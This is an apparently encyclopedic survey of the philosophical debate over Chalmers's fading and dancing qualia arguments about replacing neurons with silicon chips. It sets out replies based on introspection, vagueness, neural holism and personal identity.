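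Instead of appealing to health, Chalmers could list the conditions that we know interfere with introspection, such as distraction and self-deception. Joe has none of these. Block asks why having a half-silicon brain should not be on the list. Nobody has had one, so its absence from a list based on everyday life means very little. Block argues that we would have to study how experiences produce judgements to find out what belongs on the list, and that we can't do this by thought alone.

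Chalmers is extending a generalization from observed cases to an unobserved one, which people often do without first showing that the new case resembles the old ones in every way. The charge of begging the question would be decisive if he were trying to prove that Joe is impossible. His argument still has a weakness, because the new case differs from the old ones in exactly the respect in dispute. Mogensen finds the charge understandable and thinks the assumptions about introspection need a firmer basis. He also thinks somebody may well find a way to repair the argument, because something bizarre is so obviously going on with Joe.

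In Block's comparison, he texts himself that he has just run out of milk, which is good evidence that he used to have some. If the world had come into existence a moment ago, with all its apparent traces of the past, the text would be misleading. We know of no case of evidence failing on such a scale, but that doesn't show that it couldn't. Chalmers would agree, and would say that this helps him. He uses nearly the same hypothesis, that the world was created five minutes ago, as an example of something that may be logically possible but that nobody should take seriously.

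Joe isn't quite in that position, however, because we know that surgeons have operated on his brain, whereas we have no reason to suspect that the world began a moment ago. Similarly, if Block had let a stranger replace half the parts of his phone, he would have some reason to check the fridge.

In 2018, Michael Tye defended a version of the argument based on what the word "pain" refers to. According to Tye, before the operations Joe uses the word for a state that is essentially a matter of how it feels. If Robot feels nothing, then by the end the word must refer to a state with no feeling, so the patient must have acquired a new concept. Tye finds this puzzling because it is unlike any other case of acquiring a concept, and he concludes that neither the concept nor the feeling changes. Block replies that our concept of pain includes something like a sample of pain, so the concept would change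 as the sample changed. He adds that the lack of other such cases is no evidence against this one.

If Block is right about this, an odd consequence follows for Mandik. If Robot's word "pain" refers to something that does happen in its chips, then Robot's complaints of pain and its belief that it is in pain are both true, although nothing hurts. A version of the incorrigibility thesis would survive, but it wouldn't help anyone find out whether Robot's head aches.

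### Why believe Joe and not Robot?

Schwitzgebel's objection to Chalmers doesn't depend on his general distrust of introspection. He argues that readers who already believe Robot when it complains of a headache don't need Chalmers's argument. The argument is meant for people who doubt that Robot's complaint is evidence of a headache, yet Chalmers wants them to trust the same complaint from Joe, who after 99 operations differs from Robot by one per cent of his neurons.

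The fading may be over by then, in which case the patients who matter are nearer the middle. Schwitzgebel thinks the same difficulty arises there. Suppose the reader decides that after 70 operations the patient is probably as blank as Robot, and discounts what he says. It is then hard to see why she should trust what he said after 65. The set-up gives her no more reason to start with the trust an ordinary person deserves and extend it forward through the operations than to start with her doubts about Robot and extend them backward.

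Chalmers does have a reason for treating the two patients differently. His assumption is about conscious beings, and on the reader's own hypothesis the patient is conscious after 65 operations but not after 70. The boundary may be hard to locate, but the distinction between a patient who is conscious and one who is not isn't arbitrary. This reply shares a weakness with Mandik's principle, which is that all the evidence comes from people with ordinary brains. The claim that conscious beings are generally right about their experience is simpler than the same claim restricted to people with ordinary brains, but a reader who already suspects that neurons matter has no strong reason to prefer the simpler version.

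Schwitzgebel also explains how Joe would come to be wrong. He imagines that the brain has a single introspection module, which queries other regions and forms its judgements from their replies. He calls this a cartoon and expects real introspection to be much messier. Suppose the surgeons have replaced the region responsible for Joe's headache but haven't yet reached the module. When the module queries that region, the chips reply exactly as the old cells would have, because the surgeons chose them to do so, and Joe concludes that his head is throbbing. The reply would be the same however little his head now hurt. In *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), Schwitzgebel describes neuron replacement as "exactly the sort of case where introspection should fail".

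This removes much of the strangeness. Massive error is hard to believe when nothing could explain it, but here the design of the chips does. A defender of Chalmers might say that we could correct ordinary mistakes about experience by paying closer attention, whereas Joe could attend to his headache for a week without discovering his mistake. That is true, but the cartoon predicts it, since he would get the same result every time he checked.

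A better response on Chalmers's behalf is that if the module would receive the same signal with or without the pain, then perhaps the pain never had anything to do with the signal, even before the first operation. It would then seem to be luck that anybody is right about their headaches. Block suggests how an opponent might avoid this conclusion. He uses a theory he doesn't take seriously, that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, which are tiny structures in a cell's skeleton. Believers in the theory would say that microtubule activity causes what we consciously say in every familiar case, so our reports are accurate for a good reason, but that something else causes the same words in Joe.

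Block thinks that those who hold a less specific biological view can give the same reply. But it works best for someone who thinks that pain simply is some biological state of the brain, since then the pain itself sends the signal in an ordinary patient. The reply is harder to use for an opponent who thinks experience is something extra that neurons happen to produce and chips do not. She has to explain why the extra thing ever matched what people say about it.

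Schwitzgebel agrees with Chalmers that beings made of other materials could be conscious, but he doesn't think Joe's testimony shows it. Instead, he finds it unlikely that, of all the behaviourally sophisticated species that probably exist in the universe, humans are among a lucky few made of the right stuff.

### The same headache, but less of it

Nick Bostrom proposed in 2006 that Joe might not be mistaken. As Mogensen describes the proposal, Joe's experience has the same quality as the original, but there is less of it, in the sense in which a ward with fifty patients in pain contains less pain than a ward with a hundred. After 50 operations Joe would have only half as much of the headache, but it would still be an 8 out of 10, so he would be right to call it an 8.

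Mogensen replies that we also need to know what happens at the end of the series. If reducing the quantity never changes the quality, then Robot also has a headache of 8, however small the quantity, and Chalmers is right. If the quality stays the same until the headache suddenly disappears at the last step, then we have a possibility that Chalmers dismisses, and Bostrom does not object to his dismissing it.

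Bostrom could perhaps deny that this last step is worryingly sudden. If the quantity has already shrunk almost to nothing, very little is lost when it reaches zero, even though the headache was still at full strength. But the comparison with hospital wards fails here. We understand what it is for fifty patients, or one, to have a headache, but it is much less clear what a hundredth of one patient's headache would be if it throbbed as badly as ever.

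## A brain that is neither clearly conscious nor clearly not: the reply from vagueness

Chalmers argues that his opponents must say either that Joe's headache stops suddenly at some replacement or that it fades while Joe goes on insisting that his head is throbbing. Mogensen proposes that partway through the replacements there is no fact about whether Joe's head hurts, although if it does hurt, it hurts as much as ever. If this makes sense, someone who thinks that pain requires neurons can reject organizational invariance without having to accept that a conscious man could be wildly wrong about his own headache.

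### From bronze to gold

The proposal suits people who hold a biological theory of consciousness. They think an experience is a pattern of activity in neural tissue, much as water is H2O and not just any clear, drinkable liquid. Mogensen takes the pattern to extend across the brain, with distant groups of neurons synchronizing to encode everything the person is conscious of at that moment. He borrows this picture from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, though Dehaene thinks a computer simulation could be conscious.

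Joe's chips change only the material and preserve the pattern exactly, so it never turns into the pattern for a milder headache. With enough chips in place, it becomes unclear whether the pattern is still one of brain activity, because nobody has a rule for how many of the active parts must be neurons.

Mogensen compares Joe to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the metal with gold, keeping the shape. At some point it is indeterminate whether there is a bronze on the pedestal, and therefore whether there is a bronze of Aristotle, but there is definitely no bronze of any other philosopher. Similarly, halfway through the operations it is indeterminate whether Joe has his original experience, but he definitely has no different experience in its place.

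To see how this answers Chalmers, suppose there are 100 reasonable ways of making "brain activity" precise. The strictest standard requires 75 per cent of the active cells to be neurons, the next 74.5 per cent, and so on in half-point steps down to 25.5. A sentence is true if it is true on every standard, false if it is false on every standard, and otherwise neither, which philosophers call a truth-value gap. A sentence also has a degree of truth, given by the number of standards on which it is true. Each operation again replaces one per cent of Joe's neurons.

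| Operations completed | Neurons left | Standards met | "Joe has a headache of 8" | "Joe has a milder headache" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75% | 100 | true | false |
| 26 | 74% | 98 | neither | false |
| 50 | 50% | 50 | neither | false |
| 74 | 26% | 2 | neither | false |
| 75 | 25% | 0 | false | false |

After 50 operations it is half true that Joe has a headache of 8. This is different from saying that he has a headache of 4, and from Bostrom's idea that he has a smaller quantity of the same headache. In a 2024 working paper, Mogensen remarks that "someone is in pain" is presumably no truer when two people are in pain than when one is.

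On any one standard for what counts as brain activity, Joe is not both conscious and badly mistaken about his experience. If the pattern counts as brain activity, he has a headache of 8, as he believes. If it doesn't, he has no experience at all, and Chalmers's assumption that conscious beings are generally right about their experience does not apply to him. Block had to reject that assumption, but this reply does not require that.

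It is also not true that the headache stops in, for instance, the 51st operation, because only two of the 100 standards put the end there. (The example has sharp boundaries at the 25th and 75th operations, which a fuller theory would have to make vague.) But every standard puts the end somewhere, so it is true on all of them that the headache stops in some operation, although it is not true of any particular operation that the headache stops in it. Mogensen acknowledges this consequence, and has a second reply for readers who think it means that the headache stops suddenly after all.

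### A sentence written ever more faintly

The second reply is also for epistemicists, who think that vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot discover. On their view, there is one neuron whose replacement ends brain activity in Joe's head. His headache is at full strength until that neuron is replaced, so it disappears all at once.

Mogensen argues that this isn't absurd. He imagines writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" in pencil again and again, pressing less hard each time. The writing gets fainter, but it still describes the socks as brightly colored. Eventually he presses too lightly to leave a sentence on the page, and then nothing there describes bright socks at all. Nobody finds it mysterious that a very slight reduction in pressure can make this difference.

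An experience of a yellow jersey likewise represents something, and what carries the representation may wear out while the content stays the same. Mogensen doesn't expect Joe to notice, because when we try to attend to our experience of a blue sky, we end up attending to the blue of the sky, and noticing anything else about the experience is at least rare or difficult. The pencil analogy relies only on the familiar difference between a message and the marks that carry it, whereas the bifurcation reply needs a special equation.

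The analogy is harder to apply to a headache. Someone who attends to a headache finds that it hurts, and it isn't obvious that the headache represents the hurting in the way the sentence represents bright socks. If the hurting belongs to what carries the message, then Joe's head might hurt less and less as the carrier wears out, and he would be wrong about how much it hurts after all. Mogensen says that Joe would find such a difference hard to notice even if it existed. That is plausible for a subtle feature of seeing yellow, but much less plausible for a headache that has gone from 8 to 1.

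### Chips for the cells that encode pain

The surgeons have so far taken neurons from all over the brain. Suppose they start instead with the ones that encode Joe's headache. If these make up two per cent of the total, chips will have replaced them all after two operations. A simple biological theory implies that the headache has then gone and the rest of Joe's experience remains. He sees the uniforms, hears the crowd and believes that his head is throbbing. He is clearly conscious and badly wrong about his pain, which is what Chalmers finds so implausible.

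Mogensen considers the parallel case in which the surgeons first replace all and only the neurons that encode visual information. He denies that Joe would lose his visual experience. His reason is neural holism, the view that the cells encoding one part of an experience produce consciousness only as parts of a pattern that spans the brain. On this view, Joe has the whole original experience, including the visual part, if the whole pattern counts as brain activity, and none of it otherwise.

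For pain, this means that Joe's head still hurts after the two operations. The pattern is 98 per cent neural and meets all 100 standards, so he is right to complain. But a biological theorist then has to accept that something can hurt even though chips have replaced every cell that encoded the pain. If the surgeons had left those cells until last, the cells would be the only neurons remaining after 98 operations. Joe would then feel nothing, even though those neurons would fire exactly as before.

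Neural holism must allow that a person with damage to the visual cortex can be blind and still have other experiences. Mogensen argues that it can, because the pattern in that person's brain no longer includes visual information, whereas Joe's chips still contribute it. Likewise, the pattern would lack information about pain in someone who lost the cells that encode pain and received no replacement chips.

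The main support for neural holism comes from phenomenal holism, the view that each part of a person's experience is conscious only because it belongs to a conscious whole. This would explain why the headache, the shouting and the bright uniforms are all parts of a single experience. If the whole experience is a brain-wide pattern, and its parts are parts of that pattern, neural holism follows. Chalmers cannot easily object, because he and Tim Bayne have defended phenomenal holism, though he has since added caveats.

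Others reject holism. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme holds that local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. If so, the surgeons could remove one part of Joe's experience and leave the others. But activity confined to the back of the brain may not be available for a person to report. Lamme's theory therefore suggests that healthy people can have experiences they know nothing about, which casts doubt on Chalmers's assumption about introspection. Mogensen concludes that Chalmers can't use the fading qualia argument whether he accepts holism or rejects it for Lamme's reasons.

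In the working paper, Mogensen called the reliance on holism the "greatest weakness" of his reply, and in the published version he still grants that one can reject holism without begging the question against biological theories. Even without holism, he thinks Chalmers would have to explain why Joe's mistake is so much harder to accept than that of patients with Anton syndrome, who deny their own blindness.

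### Can consciousness have borderline cases?

Once we know how much of the statue is bronze and how much is gold, there is nothing left to find out about it. Many people feel that Joe is different, because even if we knew everything about his neurons and chips, it would still seem that his head must either hurt or not, whatever we decide to call a brain.

In a 2009 blog post, *One reason I'm worried about my concept*, Schwitzgebel could imagine a man who is neither clearly bald nor clearly not, or a half-melted bottle that is neither clearly in a backpack nor clearly out of it, but he could not imagine a similar case for consciousness. In *Borderline consciousness* (2023), he nevertheless argues that such cases exist. The alternatives are that nothing is conscious, that everything is, or that a perfectly sharp line separates what is conscious from what isn't. He thinks most people who expect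 a scientific account of consciousness should reject all three.

Schwitzgebel argues against a sharp line between conscious and non-conscious brains partly because the properties scientists propose as the basis of consciousness, such as how widely a brain shares information, come in degrees. Consciousness could still switch on suddenly, as water freezes suddenly, but many of water's properties change together when it freezes, and he finds that not every transition into or out of sleep or anaesthesia involves such a change. If consciousness could switch on while nearly everything else stayed the same, it would hardly matter to what people think and do. If the line instead marked the arrival of a tiny speck of experience, some animal should have only that speck, but it is hard to say which, since even lizards see too well to be good candidates.

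Evolution raises the same difficulty. Mogensen, citing Peter Godfrey-Smith and Schwitzgebel, points out that life developed gradually from single cells to human beings, which makes a sharp boundary between conscious and non-conscious life hard to believe.

Schwitzgebel also tries to explain why borderline consciousness seems inconceivable. In his view, we try to imagine what it would be like, but there is nothing it would determinately be like. Anyone who pictured a definite feeling would be picturing a clear case of consciousness instead. He compares the mistake to that of a schoolchild who rejects imaginary numbers because she can't picture 3i sheep.

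Michael Antony and Jonathan Simon have tried to turn the intuition into an argument. According to Schwitzgebel, Antony argues that to understand a vague concept, we must be able to conceive of a series in which something changes gradually from a clear non-instance to a clear instance. For baldness, the amount of hair changes, but there seems to be nothing suitable for consciousness. Having a point of view already implies being conscious, and a series of brains with fewer and fewer neurons would fit the concept only if we assumed a particular theory of what consciousness is.

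In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon requires that every borderline case have a description that shows why it is borderline. For example, a man's height of 5 feet 10 inches shows why he is a borderline case of "tall" among ordinary European men. Simon argues that no physical description could show this for "conscious" if we can conceive of zombies, creatures physically like us that have no experience. However fully we describe a creature's body, we can still conceive of it as a zombie, so the description can't show that its consciousness is borderline. Simon applies this argument to a brain whose neurons are moving further apart, and it would apply just as well to Joe's mixture of neurons and chips.

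Schwitzgebel replies to both of them that our concept of consciousness may be a poor guide. People in 1500 had concepts of gold and of being alive that picked out real things, even though they didn't know what the borderline cases were like. Geoffrey Hall has a different response, which *Borderline consciousness* describes as based mainly on the logic of vagueness and knowledge. If it is vague whether a state is conscious, it may also be vague whether anyone knows what it is like, so we shouldn't expect to have clear knowledge of a borderline case.

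Michael Tye, who defended the argument from the meaning of "pain", is drawn to both sides. According to a review of his book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, he tries to reconcile them by attributing a basic, contentless kind of consciousness to the smallest constituents of matter. He holds that this consciousness passes to a larger system when the system's representations are "poised" to guide action. The reviewer objects that it can be vague whether a representation is poised, so Tye still has to draw an arbitrary line. The reviewer also suggests that our feeling that consciousness must be sharp resembles the old conviction that nothing could be borderline alive, which rested on belief in a vital force.

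A sharp boundary would be a problem for Chalmers too. Antony argues in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006) that if our concept of a conscious state is sharp and correct, then familiar theories that tie consciousness to complex physical or functional properties are false, including versions of dualism on which consciousness only accompanies those properties. Chalmers shares the intuition that there are no borderline cases of consciousness, and according to Schwitzgebel, similar reasoning leads Chalmers towards the view that everything is conscious.

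The arguments that consciousness is sharp rest on what we can imagine or describe, and Schwitzgebel credibly explains why we would fail to imagine or describe borderline cases even if they existed. His own argument is stronger, but it only helps people who already expect consciousness to depend on something that comes in degrees. Mogensen is replying on their behalf. Anyone who still thinks consciousness is sharp could also use the analogy of the fading sentence, since an epistemicist can say that there is a hidden sharp line where brain activity ends.

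### Does it seem to Joe that he is in pain?

After 50 operations Joe still complains, so he seems to other people to be in pain. If judging is a matter of functional organization, he also determinately judges that he is in pain. But it is indeterminate whether he has an experience that feels like pain.

Mandik's argument now fails at a different point depending on what "seems" means. If it means judging, Joe definitely seems to himself to be in pain, but it is only half true that he is. The incorrigibility thesis is then not true of him, and after 75 operations it is false. If "seems" means feeling, the thesis holds on every standard, because on each one Joe either has a headache or feels nothing. But then it isn't true that he seems to himself to be in pain at every stage. A biological theorist can therefore consistently reject one of Mandik's premises on either reading, though this doesn't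 show that RobotPete feels nothing.

Joe may also believe that he is definitely in pain, and after 26 operations that belief is mistaken. Mogensen is not worried by this, since Robot already makes a similar mistake on any biological theory. He adds that we have no agreed cases of indeterminate consciousness for Chalmers to generalize from. Chalmers might point to people who are slowly waking up, which Schwitzgebel lists as a possible borderline case. They tend to be confused and don't confidently report throbbing headaches. But their brains are also working less well than usual, while Joe's organization is intact.

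"Pain" could also be indeterminate in a way that would affect RobotPete as well as the patients in the middle. Papineau, in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, argues that our concept of being in pain is too vague to pick out a single material property. He compares the concept to a traditional word for whale oil after people began using a petroleum product that looked and worked the same. The word covered the new product if it meant anything with that appearance and use, but not if it meant a particular substance, and perhaps nothing about how people had used the word settled which it meant. If "pain" is like this, it may be indeterminate whether it refers to something in neurons or to an organization that chips can share, and so whether RobotPete is in pain.

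Yet Papineau also writes of a person's silicon double that "it is not vague how it is for the doppelgänger himself". Schwitzgebel doesn't find this remark completely clear. If it means there is a definite fact about whether the double's head hurts, then only our word is indeterminate, and the question about RobotPete still has an answer.

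## Switching a brain circuit back and forth: the dancing qualia argument

Even if the fading qualia argument succeeds, it shows only that RobotPete feels something. When he complains of a headache, he might be feeling an itch or a glow of well-being. Philosophers call the supposed case of a functional isomorph with different experiences inverted qualia, and Chalmers admits that the fading argument can't rule it out. Suppose his silicon isomorph sees blue where he sees red. The patients in between might see intermediate colours, and none of them need be badly wrong about what they see, because when they claim to see two different shades, they may really be doing so.

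Pain is partly different, because a patient whose headache was turning into pleasure would presumably, like Joe, pass through a stage at which he felt almost nothing but still complained of pain at 8 out of 10. If the headache turned into an equally intense itch, there might be no such stage. Chalmers has another argument for cases like the itch, and he thinks it also works against absent qualia.

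### The switch

Chalmers again starts by supposing what he wants to refute, that the material of a brain affects experience. If it does, then somewhere in the series between a person and her silicon isomorph there are two systems that differ in at most a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. Suppose one is a patient whose headache is an 8. The other, whom Chalmers calls Bill, has chips where she has one small group of neurons, and his headache is a 3, though both of them say "8".

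Surgeons build a copy of Bill's silicon circuit and install it in the patient's head, beside the neurons it matches. Both circuits receive signals from the rest of her brain, which keeps their states in step, but a switch lets only one at a time send signals back. Until somebody flips the switch, the silicon circuit has no effect on her, and Chalmers says of his own case that he "might as well have eaten it". After the flip, her neurons no longer affect the rest of her brain, and she is just like Bill in every way that matters. If his headache is a 3, so is hers. When the surgeons flip the switch back, her headache is an 8 again, and they can repeat this for as long as they like.

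The patient notices nothing. The chips send the signals that the neurons would have sent, so the rest of her brain carries on as it would have without the switch. She doesn't sigh with relief or lose track of what she is saying. If judging is a matter of functional organization, she doesn't judge that anything has changed either. Chalmers thinks that even someone who rejects this view of judgement should not expect swapping one circuit for another with the same effects to produce a new thought, such as "my headache has just eased".

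Chalmers finds it incredible that a rational person could concentrate on her headache while it dropped from 8 to 3 and back, and be unable to tell. He concludes that the headache would not drop, and that the material makes no difference. The argument assumes that people can notice significant changes in their experience when they attend to it. Like the reliability principle in the fading argument, this is an empirical claim. Chalmers allows that dancing qualia may be logically possible, though only just.

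In 1995 Chalmers found dancing qualia "an order of magnitude more difficult to accept" than fading qualia, because the change is sudden and striking and happens while the patient is paying attention. He still thought the dancing argument was stronger in 1996, but Mogensen reports that by 2010 he thought the fading argument was stronger.

The dancing qualia argument needs two assumptions that the fading qualia argument does not. The patient with the switch has to be the same person before and after a flip, and the flip has to make a difference large enough to notice. In the fading argument, Joe is wrong about what he feels now, so it doesn't matter whether he is the person who had the original headache. His error also builds up over many operations, so no single operation has to make a noticeable difference to him.

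### How much of the brain to switch

Meeting one of these requirements makes the other harder to meet. If the switch controlled half the brain, flipping it might create a new person, and we wouldn't expect someone who had just come into existence to notice a change. Chalmers therefore limits the circuit to about a tenth of the brain, though he thinks 20 or 25 per cent might also be safe. But the smaller the circuit, the less difference each flip may make.

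Chalmers says that you can't get from red to blue in ten unnoticeable jumps. It is less clear that a headache of 8 can't disappear in ten such jumps. Suppose the patient can notice a change of one point but nothing smaller, and the pain declines in equal steps as chips replace more of the brain.

| Part of the brain in each circuit | Steps from 8 to 0 | Change at each step | Noticeable |
|---|---|---|---|
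| 25% | 4 | 2 points | yes |
| 20% | 5 | 1.6 points | yes |
| 10% | 10 | 0.8 points | no |
| 5% | 20 | 0.4 points | no |

With ten steps, the whole headache can disappear without any flip that the patient ought to notice. Equal steps are the worst case for Chalmers, because if one step is smaller than 0.8 points, another must be larger, though even the larger one might be less than a full point. Replying to critics worried about personal identity, he has offered to reduce the circuit to 5 per cent or less, "without too much cost". The table shows how this reduction could weaken his argument.

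Chalmers recognizes the difficulty in the case of colour. There may be nine shades between dark red and a slightly darker red, each indistinguishable from its neighbours, so the argument can't exclude a very mild inversion. He doesn't find this threatening, and he thinks it would be odd if material could change experience a little but never much. Losing a headache of intensity 8 would not be mild, however. If it happened in unnoticeable steps, Chalmers would have to go back to the fading argument and object to the idea of a patient who ends up feeling 0.8 and reporting 8.

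His better answer is that experience probably doesn't depend equally on every part of the brain. If colour experience depends mainly on a small area of visual cortex, a single flip of a small circuit could change the experience from red to blue. Similarly, if the headache depends on 2 per cent of the patient's cells, one flip could reduce it from 8 to 0.

This answer also removes a problem that Chalmers does not discuss. If the pain depended on the whole brain, the one noticeable step might come between 60 and 70 per cent replacement, so the patient with the switch would already have a brain made mostly of chips. Anyone who doubts that such a patient can judge his headache well will also doubt that he would notice it changing. But if the pain depends on a small area, the surgeons can install the switch in an otherwise ordinary brain.

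A neural holist, who thinks that cells produce experience only as parts of a brain-wide pattern, will deny that switching 2 per cent of the cells affects the headache. Mogensen also points out that Chalmers uses the dancing argument to rule out fading qualia, which Mogensen's own reply from vagueness doesn't involve. The earlier example used 100 standards for what counts as brain activity. If the switch moves a patient in that example between 60 and 50 per cent neurons, he has a headache of 8 on 70 of the standards at the higher setting and on 50 at the lower one. On the 20 standards where the switch makes a difference, he alternates between a headache of 8 and no experience. He never has a milder headache on any standard, or stays conscious through a change that he fails to notice.

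Chalmers mentions three kinds of difference that the switch can't test well, including speed and history. A circuit that runs much faster than the patient's brain won't work inside it unless the surgeons slow it down, so the switch can't settle whether speed itself affects experience. Two physically identical people might also conceivably see different colours because one was born in the Southern Hemisphere, and switching circuits can't change where a patient was born. Chalmers finds it arbitrary to suppose that either speed or history affects experience. But the inability to test history matters for the factory-built duplicate of RobotPete, because the dancing qualia argument can't show that its headache is independent of its origin.

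The third is attention. A patient absorbed in an argument might understandably fail to notice a change in a dull ache. An opponent who relies on this would have to say that the circuit's material affects only pains that people are ignoring. Presumably the ache would then have to return to its usual strength whenever the patient attended to it, and Chalmers considers this theory very unattractive.

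### "Change of experience" and "experience of change"

In *Let's Dance!*, Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) accuse Chalmers of equivocation. They agree that it would be very implausible for somebody to have dancing qualia and report no change, but they deny that the switch would put anybody in this position.

Their patient, Bob, is looking at an apple. They call the whole system of body and brain "CarboBob" when the neurons are connected and "SiliBob" when the chips are. If the material matters, CarboBob sees red and SiliBob sees blue. The experience after the flip then differs from the experience before it, which is a "change of experience". But it doesn't follow that either system has an "experience of change", in which the apple appears to turn from red to blue. Chalmers uses "change" in two senses. He establishes that the two systems' experiences differ, then treats that difference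 as a change that one system experiences.

Van Heuveln and colleagues think the slip is easy to make because CarboBob and SiliBob share everything except one circuit. Readers tend to imagine the shared part as a spectator to whom the circuit delivers colours. But if visual experience depends on the whole system, including the circuit, there is no such spectator. One could equally describe the flip as a change in which of two individuals is giving the reports. They don't insist on this description, since they think there is no agreed way of counting individuals, but they say Chalmers gives no reason to rule it out.

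Chalmers replied that he had given a reason to think the patient stays the same person. The circuit is small, and replacing a small part of someone's visual cortex is unlikely to turn her into somebody else. He doesn't rely on the patient's own sense of being the same person, because she would still have it after 75 per cent of her brain was replaced, and he thinks that replacement would not preserve her identity. He also explained that the argument needs the changing experiences to belong to one individual, though the set-up prevents her from noticing the change.

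This seems a good answer to the charge of equivocation. If the patient is one person whose headache was an 8 and is now a 3, then Chalmers has the example his argument needs, even without any experience of change. His critics have identified an assumption about personal identity, but he makes it openly, and it is plausible when the circuit is small.

They also argue that the argument cannot be repaired, because SiliBob could not experience a change. Any experience he has must go with some physical state he is in. After the flip, he is in the same physical state he would be in if the chips had been connected all along, and in that case he would have experienced no change. Chalmers can accept this, since he too holds that the patient would notice nothing.

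In another argument, van Heuveln and colleagues imagine a switch that instantly replaces Bob's entire brain with a copy in the other material and destroys the old one. The new Bob would have the same experiences even if the old Bob had never existed, so he has no access to what the old Bob felt. They think the original switch doesn't differ in any way that matters, because the disconnected circuit might as well not exist. But Chalmers limited the circuit to a tenth of the brain to distinguish his case from ones like this, and someone can consistently hold that a new brain makes a new person but a new circuit doesn't.

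Van Heuveln and colleagues' argument from memory is harder for Chalmers to answer. To notice that the apple has changed colour, SiliBob has to compare what he sees now with what he saw a moment ago. They suggest that we remember an experience by reconstructing it, using some of the same mechanisms that produced it. SiliBob's mechanisms are now silicon, so he would remember the apple as blue and find no difference. In the same way, the patient whose headache has dropped to 3 would remember the earlier pain as a 3.

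The suggestion is less convincing for pain than for colour, because people can remember that yesterday's headache was terrible without feeling the pain again. But if it is right, it explains how a single, perfectly rational person could miss a large change in her own experience. Van Heuveln and colleagues offer it to show that there is no experience of change. It works better as a reason to doubt a principle they share with Chalmers, that such a person would be able to notice the change.

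### A test that the patient cannot pass

Schwitzgebel attacked that principle in 2010, objecting to both of Chalmers's arguments. In reply to the fading argument, he pointed out that people disagree about how much they experience at any moment. Some say they constantly feel their feet in their shoes and hear every sound in the room, while others say they experience only one or a few things at a time. He thinks the two groups use words the same way and have broadly similar experiences, so at least one group must be badly wrong about ordinary experience. A possible explanation is that checking whether you feel your feet makes you feel them, much as opening a refrigerator turns on its light. If ordinary people can be this wrong about their own experience, perhaps Joe can be too.

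In reply to the dancing qualia argument, Schwitzgebel cited change blindness, in which people miss large changes in what they are looking at. Some didn't notice that they were talking to a different person after a brief interruption. He concedes that the patient with the switch would be making a more serious mistake, and that in many of these cases people aren't attending to what changes. Still, he thinks the results should make us less confident that nobody could miss a radical change in experience.

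It is also unclear whether these people miss a change in their experience or only a change in the world. Frankish (2025), in *Consciousness is not what it seems*, considers a viewer who has not noticed a car in a picture turning from red to green. If her qualia changed with the car, she can be wrong about her qualia. If they stay red until she notices, her noticing comes before the green qualia that were supposed to explain it. Schwitzgebel's argument requires the qualia to have changed with the car, and he says his point depends on experience being fairly rich. In any case, a patient with a bad headache is unlikely to be thinking about anything else, so change blindness gives little reason to expect her to miss a drop in pain from 8 to 3.

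Schwitzgebel's other point is stronger. He says that Chalmers designed the case to defeat the patient's ability to notice the change, just as philosophers design brain-in-a-vat stories to defeat the senses. A brain in a vat gets the same sensory signals as an ordinary brain, so its failure to detect the vat doesn't mean its vision is faulty. Likewise, an introspection module like the one Schwitzgebel used to explain Joe's mistake would receive the message "8" with the switch in either position.

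One reader replied that people with change blindness miss changes they could have noticed, whereas nobody could notice the effect of the switch. He found this absurd, though not contradictory. Schwitzgebel answered that he saw no reason why some changes in experience couldn't be undetectable. Another reader asked why undetectable errors should happen only to imaginary patients and not to everyone.

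Chalmers raises a similar problem for ordinary brains, whose molecules change constantly. Evolution would have kept the functions of the brain's parts fairly stable, but not necessarily their other properties. If those properties affect experience, everyone's headaches may be constantly changing in intensity without anyone noticing. We normally dismiss this possibility because we assume that we would notice. An opponent who gives up that assumption for the patient with the switch can no longer rely on it in her own case.

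A biological theorist could still draw a line between neurons and chips. If pain is a biological state of neurons, a neuron that exchanges a few molecules is still in that state, so there is no reason to expect the pain to change. Chalmers says the only principled place to draw a line is at the level of function. The biological theorist will disagree, but she has to explain why being a neuron matters to pain when molecular differences between neurons do not.

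Chalmers adds that someone could in principle install the switch in his head and ask him what happened. He thinks this would be pointless, because he would certainly report that nothing had changed. He also says the report would make him more convinced of organizational invariance and would be hard for anyone else to dispute. But he would give the same report if his experience were dancing, so the report could not be evidence for either hypothesis.

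### Complaining of pain while feeling pleasure

Hawthorne's *Direct Reference and Dancing Qualia* describes a physical duplicate whose qualia change, rather than a patient with chips in his head. Philosophers who, like Chalmers, think that the laws connecting brains with experiences could have been different usually accept that there could be zombies. Hawthorne observes that they should then accept stranger physical duplicates too, such as one who has experiences only on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Another possible duplicate has the same experiences as Hawthorne throughout its life, except that on one occasion when it complains of pain, it has the qualia he has in moments of intense pleasure, and it doesn't notice anything odd.

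Suppose that this happens when the duplicate has stubbed its toe. It swears, hops about and believes that its foot hurts, but it feels bliss. If such a creature is possible, then believing that one is in pain does not guarantee that one is. Checking again would not help, because the duplicate would again conclude that its foot hurt. One might avoid this result by holding that what someone believes about an experience depends partly on the experience itself, as Chalmers has suggested in discussing zombies. The duplicate's belief would then differ from Hawthorne's, but the duplicate would express it in the same words and could not tell that it was different.

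Hawthorne draws a conclusion about certainty from another pair of physical duplicates, Fred and Twin Fred. Someone tells each of them that the right half of his visual field will change colour several times in the next five minutes without his noticing. This is a lie in Fred's case, since he sees red throughout, but it is true of Twin Fred. After four minutes, each compares the two halves and hesitantly judges that they are the same colour. Fred is right, but Twin Fred is wrong because the right half of his visual field is now blue.

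Hawthorne thinks Fred and Twin Fred should both hesitate to judge that the colour on the left is the same as the colour on the right, though neither would hesitate to judge that the colour on the left is the same as itself. Some philosophers hold that when we form a concept by attending to an experience, the concept's content is simply that kind of experience. Hawthorne objects that on this theory Fred's correct judgement about left and right would have the same content as the trivial judgement, although only the trivial one is certain. If Twin Fred is possible, nobody can be certain, just by reflecting, that the throbbing in her left temple is the same kind of pain as the throbbing in her right.

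Chalmers answers that Twin Fred's mind is working abnormally. He imagines someone tampering with Fred so that Fred sometimes thinks that 5 + 7 is 12 and sometimes thinks that it is 14, and can't tell the difference. Perhaps Fred would not be justified in either thought, but a thinker whose mind worked properly could still know that the sum is 12 just by thinking about it.

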